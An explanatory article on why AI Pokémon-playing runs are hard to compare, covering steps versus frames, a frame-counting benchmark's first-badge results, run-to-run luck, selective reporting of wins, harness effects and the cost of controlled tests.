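These runs are hard to rank, partly because the amount of play in a step varies so much. In the FireRed run, Fable pressed an average of 3.3 buttons per turn. The author had earlier tried Opus 4.8 in the same harness, and it never pressed more than three at once, while a local Qwen model pressed a single button 60% of the time. Opus 4.7 used fewer steps than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, but it could send longer sequences, and one viewer suspected that it had used more button presses.

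Dividing steps by hours shows how much the pace varied between projects.

| Run | Result | Steps | Hours | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Finished Blue | 106,505 | 813 | 131 |
| GPT-5.1 | Finished Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, partway through | In Silph Co. in Red | 48,854 | Over 300 | Under 163 |
| Claude Fable 5, replication | Past the first badge in FireRed | 2,000 | 6.75 | 296 |

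GPT-5.1 used about 11 times fewer steps than Gemini but only 7.5 times fewer hours. Neither number measures how much better GPT-5.1 is, because the games and harnesses differed and Zhang was still changing Gemini's harness during its run. Earlier comparisons between Gemini and Claude came with similar warnings. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* called the comparison "not a rigorous benchmark", and Zhang asked viewers on the *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page not to treat the two streams as a serious race.

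*SpeedrunBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, counts frames, the pictures that the Game Boy draws about 60 times a second, so it does not need to define a step. Its task in Pokémon Blue is to win the first badge as quickly as possible.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
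| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled around when Professor Oak hands over the Pokédex and never reached Route 2. Frame counts can't show whether it was looping, misreading the screen or following a false belief.

#### Luck

Even with the same model, harness and measure, two runs can differ a lot. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues ran five models in one harness through the start of Emerald. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes to beat the first Gym Leader, a factor of 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run of Blue was twice as fast as its first, and Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6-sol in frames is a factor of 1.8. If those models vary as much as Sonnet did, luck alone could produce either gap. It could also explain a twofold lead in the Crystal race, but an eightfold lead would be much harder to explain that way.

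Luck should partly even out over a long game. If a game had 20 equally long parts and luck in each was independent, the total number of steps would vary only about a quarter as much, in percentage terms, as the number in a single part. But a few obstacles can take up most of a run. Opus 4.5 spent 70% of its steps in two buildings, so a lucky find in Silph Co. could have shortened the whole run by tens of thousands of steps.

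A single win shows that a model and its harness can finish the game, but it is weak evidence of how often they would, since a pair that finishes only one attempt in 20 could also produce a win. If a developer tries ten times and reports only a success, a 20% chance per attempt is enough to give them an 89% chance of at least one win to report. A single failure is equally weak evidence that a model can't finish.

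#### Separating the model from the harness

To separate the effects of the model and the harness, researchers have to test several models in several harnesses. *The PokeAgent Challenge* did some of this and found that general coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI lost track of the game over thousands of decisions and often made wrong assumptions about their progress. The same models succeeded in a harness built for Pokémon, which had a helper that checked whether the player had achieved its goals. This suggests that models' trouble judging their progress depends partly on the harness, though the Pokémon harness also had route planning and other aids.

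The paper also reports that models without any harness completed effectively 0% of the route to the first gym. In *Continual Harness*, published two months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of a longer list of milestones with what Karten and colleagues call a minimalist harness. These results don't necessarily conflict, because that harness included a text map showing where the player could walk, and the model may have been newer. A "minimal" setup can therefore mean anything from a bare screenshot to a readable map.

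The Emerald table also shows that the self-refining harness helped Pro and hurt Flash-Lite, so its effect depends on the model. Results from only one model can't show how much the harness matters in general.

Cost is the main obstacle to doing this for whole games. A commenter on *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* estimated that Gemini 3 Pro's 1.88 billion tokens would cost $22,560 at the output price. At that rate, forty runs, ten for each combination of two models and two harnesses, would cost about $900,000. Tests that stop at the first badge are far cheaper, but they would miss the much later stalls that mattered most on the Claude stream.

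Starting from saved games at known trouble spots, such as the entrances to Silph Co. and Victory Road, would cost less. Researchers could give each model 20 attempts of 2,000 steps at each place, first with a critic and then without. They would have to start every attempt with the same notes, because good notes also help a model get through.
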